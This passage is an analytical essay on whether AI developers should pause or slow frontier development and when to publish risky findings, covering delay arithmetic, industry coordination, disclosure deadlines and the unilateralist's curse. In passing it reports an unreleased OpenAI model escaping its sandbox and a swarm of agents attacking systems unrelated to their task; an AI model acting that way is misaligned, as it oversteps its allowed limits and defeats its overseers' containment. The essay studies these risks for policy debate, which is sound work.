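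A sceptic can object that people gave up many of these technologies because they did not work or were not profitable, so there was no temptation to resist. Maas accepts this for some of his cases. AI Impacts raises a related doubt about its own cases, which it calls the biggest reason to question them. Society would gain from more nuclear power, but much of the gain would be better public health, which a power company cannot sell. It is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by finishing their vaccines two months earlier. The potential gain for any one actor may therefore have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

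In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas replies that people remember the weapons that were built and the treaties that failed, but mostly forget the projects that were cancelled. When a state drops a project because of its risks, later observers tend to assume that it would never have worked and that the state knew this. His list is therefore probably too short. The point about memory is fair, but many of the forgotten projects must have been ones that would have failed anyway, so nobody knows how often people have turned down a technology that was workable and profitable.

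Most of the states that considered building nuclear weapons ended up without them, but the weapons still exist. Restraint by most actors is enough only if the harm grows with the number of builders. AI Impacts notes that someone worried about nuclear waste will think two power plants are about twice as bad as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world.

Maas also lists features that made earlier restraint easier and that AI lacks or has to a lesser degree: a distant, uncertain payoff with nothing to sell in the meantime, control of the work by one institution, and public dislike of the technology. AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next. AI Impacts adds that AI is no longer a young field that a few respected scientists could steer, since many people have built careers in it. Inspectors can also recognize a nuclear plant early in its construction,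 but a data centre training an AI may look just like one updating a search engine.

Several companies will probably keep building frontier models unless something makes them all stop, since they already have money, staff and customers. Expecting this doesn't require believing that AI development is inevitable, and how fast they will go is uncertain.

### What one developer's delay buys

A developer who cannot stop a technology may still be able to delay it. The length of the delay depends on how far behind the nearest rival is.

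Suppose a leading laboratory would reach some dangerous capability in 12 months and its nearest rival in 18. If the leader pauses for 3 months, it still arrives first, in month 15, and the capability comes 3 months late. If the leader pauses for a year, the rival arrives first, in month 18, and the capability comes only 6 months late. The delay would be the same if the leader gave up for good. Restraint by the leader alone delays the capability by the length of its pause or the rival's lag, whichever is shorter.

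This changes if the rival depends on the leader's work. Rivals read the leader's papers, hire its staff and train on its models' outputs. Suppose the rival needs 6 months to catch up with where the leader stands today, and after that works only half as fast because it has nobody to copy. The remaining 12 months of progress then take it 24 months. It arrives in month 30, and the leader has bought 18 months by stopping. More generally, if the rival's lag is *g*, the leader had *R* months to go, and the rival works alone at a fraction *v* of its usual speed, a leader that stops for good buys

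*g* + *R*(1/*v* − 1) months.

When the rival is fully independent, *v* is 1 and only the lag remains. The other exception is when the rival slows down too. If both laboratories pause for a year and nobody else is close, the capability arrives a year late.

In a second essay on November 30, 2026, which announced a delay at his own company, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage on the forum LessWrong. By these rough figures, one American company that stopped could delay progress by a few months at most if its competitors did not depend on it. If all the American companies stopped and Chinese developers were independent of them, the delay could be 6 to 12 months.

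The step Anthropic actually took was much smaller. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Amodei said the delay was mainly to protect the weights better against theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. He added that no security or safety incident had prompted the delay.

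Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, found that the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thought this a slight underestimate. That is less than a tenth of the delay. Lifland points out that Anthropic did not stop its other research and development. Its researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, and the run that starts in January can use what they find, while competitors also keep working.

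The same forecasters expect more from a recurring rule. Anthropic said it would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next ones. Lifland's group estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants legislators to consider, would postpone the first by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. That estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. These figures are medians of wide distributions, so the comparison between the measures is more useful than any single number.

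The effect of a pause depends on how the developer uses the time as well as on how long it lasts. A rival that steals the leader's weights almost catches up, so six weeks spent on security could protect a lead of several months. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a pause is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and was going to use its computing power for the later stages of training anyway.

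Amodei's aims require far more than a few days. In the September essay, he wrote that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. With today's models, he thought, "an extra year or two" of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. But by his own figures, American companies lead by only 6 to 12 months, so American restraint cannot provide that time unless Chinese developers also slow down or fall further behind. He proposed pursuing both, by coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so considers an international deal probably necessary.

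### Slowing down together

By then other laboratory leaders had also called for a slower pace. OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). On September 6, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) covered a call by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for the industry to slow down. OpenAI disclosed the same day that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every human workday.

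Amodei published his first essay within a week. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for other companies. Leaders of other large AI companies also called for a slowdown (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

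Pachocki made a more specific proposal on November 22, suggesting "common limits" on development that companies would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One advance he wanted first was a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. A common limit addresses the main weakness of restraint by one company, because a developer that stops at the limit does not fall behind the others.

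The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually follows, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Log-perplexity is the average loss over a long text, so a lower value means better prediction. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. If Pachocki was using natural logarithms, a model at that level typically gives the right token a probability of about one half.

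Davidmanheim objected that laboratories divide text into tokens differently. For example, two models might have the same total loss of 91 on a passage (the numbers are invented). If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 182, their average losses per token are 0.7 and 0.5, so the second appears to be far past a limit that the first has only just reached. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look more advanced than they are. Averaging over characters instead would remove this particular distortion, and Pachocki also proposed using other measurements.

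Agreeing on the limit will be harder. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be set or when it should take effect, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *OpenAI主动提议给AI发展“限速”，警告2027年AI或开始自我加速* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea and took employees through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. But The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted a "reality check" on how difficult it is to get all the frontier developers to agree. Some forms of coordination between competitors also raise legal problems, and Amodei expects companies to need government support to coordinate in these ways.

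So far the calls for a slowdown have not slowed the field much. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported on November 5 that an outside group had found Anthropic developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. The finding came almost two months after Amodei's first essay, but before the delay in pretraining.

### Whether a less careful builder excuses a careful one

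Even if someone else will build the technology and one developer's restraint would hardly delay it, it doesn't follow that the developer is justified in building it. Defenders of the slave trade told the British Parliament that if Britain gave it up, France would take it over. William Wilberforce answered in 1789 that by this reasoning people would be free to rob and murder whenever someone else would otherwise commit the crime.

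The argument is stronger when the substitute would do more harm. The philosopher Bernard Williams described such a case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but he learns that if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research more zealously. Someone who judges acts only by their results would tell George to accept. Williams thought this overlooked George's special responsibility for what he does himself, as opposed to what the other man does.

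Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on the act. An act that is wrong in itself, such as murder, stays wrong even if someone else would do something worse. Training an AI model is seldom wrong in itself. Most objections to it concern the risk of harm, so the people who raise them should care whether a developer's participation raises or lowers that risk. A careful developer who actually lowers the total risk has a good reason to take part.

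Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley, supposed that things have an 80% chance of going right if Anthropic develops AI quickly and 60% if anyone else in the race does. He concluded that it would be a bad bet for Anthropic to stop alone, because that would raise the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%.

That conclusion assumes that someone else is certain to build the system. If the others would build it with probability *q* after the careful developer withdraws, the risk from withdrawing is 40% × *q*. At *q* = 0.5 this is 20%, the same as the risk from building, and at any lower *q* the careful developer increases the risk by building. The comparison also assumes that the careful developer will finish first. If it has only one chance in three of finishing first, and its presence makes the others hurry, raising their risk from 40% to 50%, the total risk is one-third of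 20% plus two-thirds of 50%. That is 40%, the same as it would have been without the careful developer.

A developer is also a poor judge of how careful it is. Every laboratory can believe that its rivals are more reckless, but they cannot all be right, and the belief is convenient for a company that wants to build anyway. Outside evaluators with the access that Amodei proposes could at least test that belief.

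The argument is often about countries rather than companies. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* holds that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI, because the leaders can shape the rules that govern it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the grave danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when industry, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh those factors. The fear of a worse builder is reasonable when that builder would use AI to oppress people, but it has less force when the main danger is that nobody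 can control the system, because it then matters much less who builds it.

Even where the argument succeeds, it justifies only as much speed as the developer needs to stay ahead of the careless rival. Taken strictly, it would also justify a laboratory in building a system that it expects to have a 90% chance of causing disaster, if a rival's system would carry a 95% chance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he accepts a limit to the argument and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely.

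### How a belief in inevitability can make itself true

A forecast about whether a rival will build something can affect whether it gets built. If two laboratories each expect the other to go ahead, each may go ahead for that reason alone, and both will then feel that their forecast was correct.

Suppose two laboratories would both prefer that neither builds a certain system, but each would hate to be the only one holding back. The table gives the value of each outcome to one laboratory, in invented units. The values for the other are the same, with the roles reversed.

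| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Laboratory holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Laboratory builds | 7 | 4 |

If the laboratory thinks there is a 70% chance that its rival will hold back, holding back is worth 7 and building is worth 6.1, so it holds back. If it puts the chance at 40%, holding back is worth 4 and building 5.2, so it builds. Holding back is the better choice whenever it puts the chance above 4/7, or about 57%. Only the laboratory's estimate of its rival differs between the two cases, not the technology or what the laboratories want. An influential person can therefore bring the system about by persuading both laboratories that it is inevitable, or prevent it by persuading each that the other will wait.

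Beliefs about what a rival will do matter less if each laboratory most wants to win. If the 7 in the table were 12, building would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Reassurance would then achieve nothing, and only a change in the rewards or penalties, such as a binding agreement, would help. Frontier companies probably want both to slow down and to win. Their leaders have said publicly that they want a slower pace, but the first company to reach a new capability can earn a great deal from it.

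False beliefs about what others will do, or will allow, have shaped technology before. For centuries nobody pursued mechanized sawmills in England because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, according to Maas's Verfassungsblog essay. Fear of a rival can instead lead people to build a technology. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the atomic bomb project because he feared that Germany would build the bomb first. He left at the end of 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up, but nearly all his colleagues carried on.

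Much of the evidence about what other AI developers will do comes from the AI companies' own conduct. Amodei hopes for what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company's safe practices spread to its competitors. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he has found that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. If example works this well, it is hard to argue that a leader's restraint changes nothing. But a leader also sets an example by moving fast. Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic induces others to race by racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

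Public calls to slow down might weaken the expectation that everyone will press on, but rivals have little reason to believe a call from someone who gives up nothing by making it. OpenAI gave something up when it published its internal perplexity scores with Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki acknowledged that the scores show competitors more clearly where the company stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic also gives something up by delaying six weeks. The delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days, but competitors may take it as a sign that others would wait if they waited too.

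## When publishing a finding does more harm than good

When a laboratory finishes a piece of research, publishing all of it is the normal choice and usually the right one, but some true findings would also help people who want to do harm. Bostrom (2011) named this problem in *Information Hazards*, which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

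Three of the types of information hazard on Bostrom's list matter most for research. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea whose details a capable reader can work out alone. Bostrom's example is using nuclear fission to make a bomb, and he adds that merely showing something to be possible can encourage others to try it. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to information that is already public. An attacker has to search among countless ways of doing harm, and experts who publicly agree on the most worrying one shorten that search.

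A laboratory that publishes a result but withholds the details addresses the data hazard but not the idea hazard. AI is weakening this compromise because AI agents can now work out many of the details themselves. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose agents found an unpatched software flaw from only a rough idea of what it involved, well before the public patch came out.

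Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, because the benefits of the information far outweigh the risks. Clumsy suppression can also backfire. When Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, it became a bestseller. Secrecy also concentrates power in the people who keep the secrets.

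### What attackers and defenders gain

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) judge whether publishing a finding is harmful by asking whether it helps those who would cause harm more than those who would prevent it. They consider only deliberate misuse and leave out the other benefits of openness, such as economic growth and faster science, so a finding could fail their test and still be worth publishing.

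How much a publication helps attackers depends largely on whether they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another anyway. A state with its own research institutes may well discover it, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable wrongdoers, since many others have less talent and computing power. Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Some publications contain everything they need, while others are useless without a large investment and more expertise. Even purely defensive work can help attackers, because the design of a system for detecting attacks also shows how to avoid detection.

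Publishing a finding most helps people who are skilled enough to use it but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". When a laboratory shares code or weights as well as the idea, the zone shifts from well-funded rivals towards people with less skill or money.

Researchers often add that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would have them ignore this and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good answer when the researchers could all hold back together, since otherwise each can excuse publication by pointing to the others. It is less convincing when the field can't influence the other group. If a company abroad has already announced that it will post the same code next week, withholding it until then achieves very little, whatever the rest of the field would prefer.

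Defenders gain nothing from a publication if they already knew what was in it. A warning is worth most when there are many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which one attackers will use, and least when a technology has a single, obvious misuse. The benefit of a useful warning depends on how many people start looking for a solution, whether they can find one, and whether it reaches everyone who needs it. A company can fix its website for all visitors at once, but door locks have to be replaced one by one.

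### Why software security favours disclosure after a repair

AI researchers took many of their arguments about publication from computer security. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse and called its policy an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. Researchers who published similar models also drew on computer security to argue against the delay, saying that malicious people would easily build their own models and that defenders had to study the threat.

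Shevlane and Dafoe accept this reasoning for software flaws because programmers can often write a fix within weeks. The fix removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Flaws are also plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries, so attackers may well find the same one. The usual practice is to tell the software's maker privately, wait for a fixed period and then publish. The deadline matters because without one, the maker can leave the flaw unfixed.

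Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a program that many hospitals use, and attackers would find it themselves in six months. The program's maker would need three months to repair it, and the repair would then reach every hospital at once. If attackers used the flaw before anyone had reported it, the hospitals would need two months to work out how the attackers got in, and the maker would start on the repair only after that.

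If the researcher publishes now, attackers and the maker learn of the flaw on the same day, and attackers can use it for the three months the repair takes. If the researcher tells the maker first and publishes three months later, the repair arrives before attackers find the flaw, so they can't use it. If the researcher says nothing, attackers find the flaw in month 6, the hospitals understand the attacks in month 8, and the repair arrives in month 11. Silence is the worst choice because it gives attackers five months to use the flaw.

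Suppose no repair is possible. Over the first two years, publishing immediately gives attackers all 24 months to exploit the flaw. Telling the maker first and publishing three months later gives them 21, since the maker cannot use the extra time to fix it. Staying silent gives them 18, so it is the best choice.

| Choice | Months of use for attackers, if a repair takes 3 months | Months of use in the first 2 years, if no repair exists |
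|---|---:|---:|
| Publish now | 3 | 24 |
| Tell the maker first, publish after 3 months | 0 | 21 |
| Say nothing | 5 | 18 |

Counting months leaves out the number of attackers. Suppose two groups would find the flaw themselves, and fifty could use it after reading about it. If the maker can repair the flaw, publishing now gives fifty groups three months each, or 150 group-months, while silence gives two groups five months each, or 10 group-months. Immediate publication then looks worse than silence even for a repairable flaw, although telling the maker first is still the best choice. If there is no repair, the totals are 1,200 group-months for publishing now and 36 for silence.

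Telling the maker first also helps less if attackers would soon find the flaw themselves. If they needed one month instead of six, and the repair took three, they would have two months to exploit the flaw, compared with three if the researcher had published at once. AI is having roughly this effect on software security. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, reports that Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, now finds several a week in programs where it once found a few a year. Attackers have similar tools, so several people are more likely to find the same flaw.

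Project Zero used to give makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, plus 30 for users to install the patch. On November 13, 2026 it dropped the extra 30 days, and it will cut the deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a cut from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting January 1, 2027. Anthropic said different people were already finding the same flaw more often.

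A shorter deadline helps only if makers work faster in response. If attackers need one month and the maker needs three, whatever the deadline, publishing after one month still leaves a two-month gap before the fix and tells many more attackers about the flaw. Makers raised this concern with Project Zero. Some also feared that companies facing an impossible deadline would stop trying to meet it. Silvanovich gives these concerns as the reason for shortening the deadline in steps.

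Attackers can also learn about a flaw by comparing the program before and after the patch. AI has made this so fast that Silvanovich considers it reasonable to assume that they can use a flaw as soon as its patch appears. Project Zero therefore sees no point in withholding the details while users install the patch, and thinks the delay may give users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch before sharing full technical details. The choice between these policies depends on how many attackers can't work from the patch alone. A delay still protects users from those attackers, but their number falls every month.

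### Findings with no repair

Some computer flaws take a long time to fix. Anthropic will agree on separate disclosure timetables for critical infrastructure, where new software is hard to install, and Project Zero has made exceptions for a few flaws in computer chips. In other fields, there may be no fix. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a paper on making a dangerous virus has less defensive value if nobody can develop a vaccine, and that HIV still has none. They also imagine someone in the 1960s publishing research on enriching uranium, which would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities but hardly helped them build bunkers to protect their own.

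In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only full remedy was to stop using master keys, which are useful, and to replace locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publication was normal, and each side was following a custom that suited its field.

Much misuse of AI exploits weaknesses that, like flaws in locks, are harder to fix than flaws in software. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the phone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognizing one another by voice, which no software patch can change. A program that detects artificial speech might help, but it would require monitoring ordinary calls and would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also train their systems to evade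 a detector, which is a reason not to make it freely available.

From these properties, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They did not measure the size of that fraction. Social weaknesses can also usually be repaired at least in part. For example, a company that knows voices can be imitated can require a second check before it transfers money. But each company has to learn such habits separately, and the technique improves in the meantime.

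Later improvements to a model are another reason for caution. Researchers soon began to make it easier to direct what GPT-2 wrote. The difficulty of doing so had been one objection to OpenAI's delay in releasing the model, since it meant GPT-2 would be a poor tool for propaganda. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore advise researchers to judge a line of work by the models and methods likely to follow from it, as well as by the paper itself.

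### The drug-discovery study of 2022

Fabio Urbina and colleagues published a finding of this kind in 2022. Urbina and Sean Ekins worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for new medicines. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to tell a security conference how people might misuse such technology, a question the researchers said had never occurred to them. They showed that software for designing medicines could also propose highly toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted to be even more toxic. They did this entirely on a computer, and turning a predicted molecule into a weapon would take much more work.

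The authors published the general result and withheld details of the method, though the journal's reviewers could see them. Ekins, the company's chief executive, later wrote in a set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, that the Swiss laboratory approved the article before submission and that the editor and reviewers then removed more than the authors already had.

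In Bostrom's terms, the authors limited the data hazard but accepted an idea hazard and a large attention hazard, since newspapers and broadcasters in many countries covered the article. They had a reason to want attention, because a warning is valuable when the people who could take precautions have not thought of the danger. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the article as a "wake-up call" for drug-discovery companies. The authors also briefed the White House science office. One of them, Filippa Lentzos, said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the work could be a "useful springboard" for policy.

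Officials have paid more attention to the risk since then. Ekins lists invitations to speak to several American agencies, to the Australia Group, in which governments coordinate export controls, and at a workshop of the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. He and his colleagues later recommended that developers use waiting lists and controlled online access for such software, and that scientists get more training in ethics. It is less clear whether this has made misuse less likely. In the slides, Ekins asks whether the work should have happened at all, and worries that restrictions on AI could become part of a broader attack on science.

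Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, made nearly the opposite complaint, arguing that the world already had enough chemical weapons, so it was unreasonable to fear that AI would invent more. On this view, the article had added little to the danger, because anyone able to make such a weapon could choose one that chemists already know.

### Compared with what?

Von Csefalvay's objection concerns marginal risk, the risk that a publication or release adds to what people can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed the idea for open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The marginal risk of a model that gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens depends on how much more someone can do with it than with a search engine alone. Kapoor and colleagues also compare open-weight models with closed ones and warn against assuming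 that a closed model is safe, since its safeguards can fail.

They ask anyone who claims that a release is dangerous to take six steps:

1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of the risk that the model adds.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

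Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to seven studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that none of the six by itself showed an increased risk, but not that the six were wrong. The test can also count against release. They found a considerable marginal risk from models that make sexual images of real people without their consent, because these models were easier to use than earlier tools and had already caused harm.

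In early 2024, they judged the marginal risk to be low for programs that search software for flaws. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open-weight models, and they assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools and that the balance would not change dramatically as models improved. Project Zero's new deadlines suggest that the second assumption is no longer safe. The 2024 judgment is out of date, but the method can still be used because it requires people to state the assumptions that later events may overturn.

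The case for publication is strong when marginal risk is taken into account. Determined attackers already have much of the knowledge, or soon will, and they don't follow journals' rules. Secrecy therefore hurts defenders most, because there are more of them and they mostly do follow the rules. Someone who wants to protect a hospital can't test its systems against an attack that nobody will describe, and few researchers will work on a problem they have never heard of. If a finding adds almost nothing to what attackers can do but alerts thousands of defenders, withholding it makes people less safe.

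Measuring only the risk that each release adds is less reassuring when the harm can't be undone, because small additions accumulate. Suppose that each new model raises the risk of a catastrophic attack by 5% over what earlier models had made possible. Each increase looks minor, but fifteen of them double the risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) compared this to the story of the frog in slowly heating water. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers must not justify one open-weight release by comparing it with the last, since they can withdraw a closed model but not released weights.

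Competition makes the problem worse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Google DeepMind's safety framework lets the company justify deploying a model partly on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond that of competitors' models. If every company reasons this way, each can use the others' models to justify its own while the total risk rises, much as each can say that someone else will build the technology anyway. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that companies have no common baseline. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations of open-weight models still do not systematically compare them with existing tools.

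A fixed baseline would solve part of this problem. Developers could compare each model with what people could do in, say, January 2024, to track the total increase. Better defences can also hold the total down, as the January 2025 report points out. The comparison is still useful when a harm is irreversible, because one more copy of a recipe that is in every university library adds almost no risk, however terrible its use would be. But irreversibility raises the standard of proof, so someone who wants to publish should have good evidence that the knowledge is already available in a usable form.

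### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Published AI research would be less worrying if AI gave defenders the advantage over attackers, but the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called the balance unclear. It reported that in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organizers had planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. But an attacker needs only one serious flaw, so a defender has to find and repair them all. On the other hand, most attacks take several steps, and each step gives defenders a chance to notice.

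*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) had AI agents attack and defend identical systems in live contests. It found no significant advantage for attackers when a defence counted as successful only if the agent had patched the system and kept it running. This is useful evidence against the idea that AI naturally favours attack, but the defending agents could patch their machines at once. A hospital may have to wait for the manufacturer to release a patch, test it and find a quiet hour to install it.

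Most of the evidence for an attackers' advantage concerns the effort each side needs. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that a shortage of skilled attackers once protected small targets, because a tailored attack on them wasn't worth an expert's time. An AI agent can try thousands of them with little effort and needs to succeed only occasionally. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) observe in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that defenders may spend hours or days checking a false report of a flaw that an AI produced in seconds. They think defensive AI may restore the balance in the long run, though attackers can also target the defensive agents.

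By September 2026, AI was measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit software flaws, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster, and it helps defenders write patches faster, but it does much less to speed up the installation of those patches. Attackers therefore probably have the advantage for now wherever patches spread slowly, as in old equipment and neglected systems. Software that updates itself may end up safer than before. The situation seems worse for defenders in biology, where a study cited by Bengio and colleagues suggests that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

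These considerations affect how researchers should publish, though they don't settle whether a particular paper should appear. Zhuo and colleagues make one of the strongest cases for studying attacks. They argue that safeguards on commercial models do not stop attackers who run their own models. Yet they would confine agents that can attack to audited test networks, and use what these agents learn to train others that can only defend. So even people who consider research on attacks essential may not want to publish everything it produces.

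### How researchers handle the risk in practice

Researchers who build such agents mostly do not follow that advice. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present AI agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission. About two-thirds of the papers came from a database of published research, and the rest were preprints. They scored each paper on eleven points, such as whether it discusses misuse and whether it tells defenders how to protect themselves.

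They found that 57% of the papers acknowledge that the work is dual-use, but only 15% report a concrete measure against misuse, such as restricting access to the code or advising defenders on how to stop AI attackers specifically. The share rises to 33% if general security advice counts. By contrast, 91% describe how the researchers kept the agent from doing damage during their own experiments. Even among the 31 papers that acknowledge dual use, 48% report no countermeasure of any kind.

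Happe and Cito found that 39% of the papers released their code and another 11% printed the instructions given to the model. Only 7% reported withholding the code or restricting access to it for security reasons, while 43% did not mention whether it was available. Some researchers in that last group may have withheld it out of caution without saying so. Happe and Cito stress that they measured what papers report, which is not always what researchers did. Of the papers that shared code or instructions, 70% recognized the danger, compared with 44% of the rest, so releasing code does not show indifference.

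These authors may have had good reasons to publish. Nearly all the agents used known attacks, for which defences often exist, and other researchers need code to check results. But only 7% of the papers explicitly compare the benefits and harms and state why the authors decided to go ahead.

Six leading security conferences now set ethical requirements and may reject papers that do not meet them. Of the six, only USENIX Security requires every paper to list measures against harm, and even there authors can list unmitigated risks instead. Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will solve the problem, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing a danger without reducing it.

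## Who should decide whether to publish

Careful researchers can disagree about whether to publish a finding, and often any one of them can publish it without asking the others. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

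This is an example of the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, the decision tends to fall to whoever most overestimates the step's value. The publication of how the hydrogen bomb works may be a real case. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew, and each had chosen to keep it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it, because they believed that secrecy let a small elite decide nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong.

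### Ten groups with the same finding

The curse does not require anyone to be selfish or biased. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each actor wants to publish only if that would benefit everyone, and the true value of publishing, *V*, is the same whoever does it. Nobody knows *V*. Each actor estimates it with a random error, independent of the others' errors, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is smaller than *x*, one actor recognizes a harmful finding with probability *F*(−*V*), and all *N* actors recognize it with probability *F*(−*V*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The chance that at least one of them publishes is therefore

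1 − *F*(−*V*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

The chance that at least one actor publishes wrongly grows with every actor who joins. If the errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 and *V* is −1, a single actor publishes wrongly about 16% of the time, and with four actors the chance is about 50%. Something similar happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the item is worth.

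Suppose ten research groups hold the same harmful finding, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. All ten judge it correctly with probability 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. If they instead vote and publish only with a majority, at least six of the ten must make the same mistake for the finding to be published. By the binomial distribution, the chance of that is about 0.015%, or one in 6,800.

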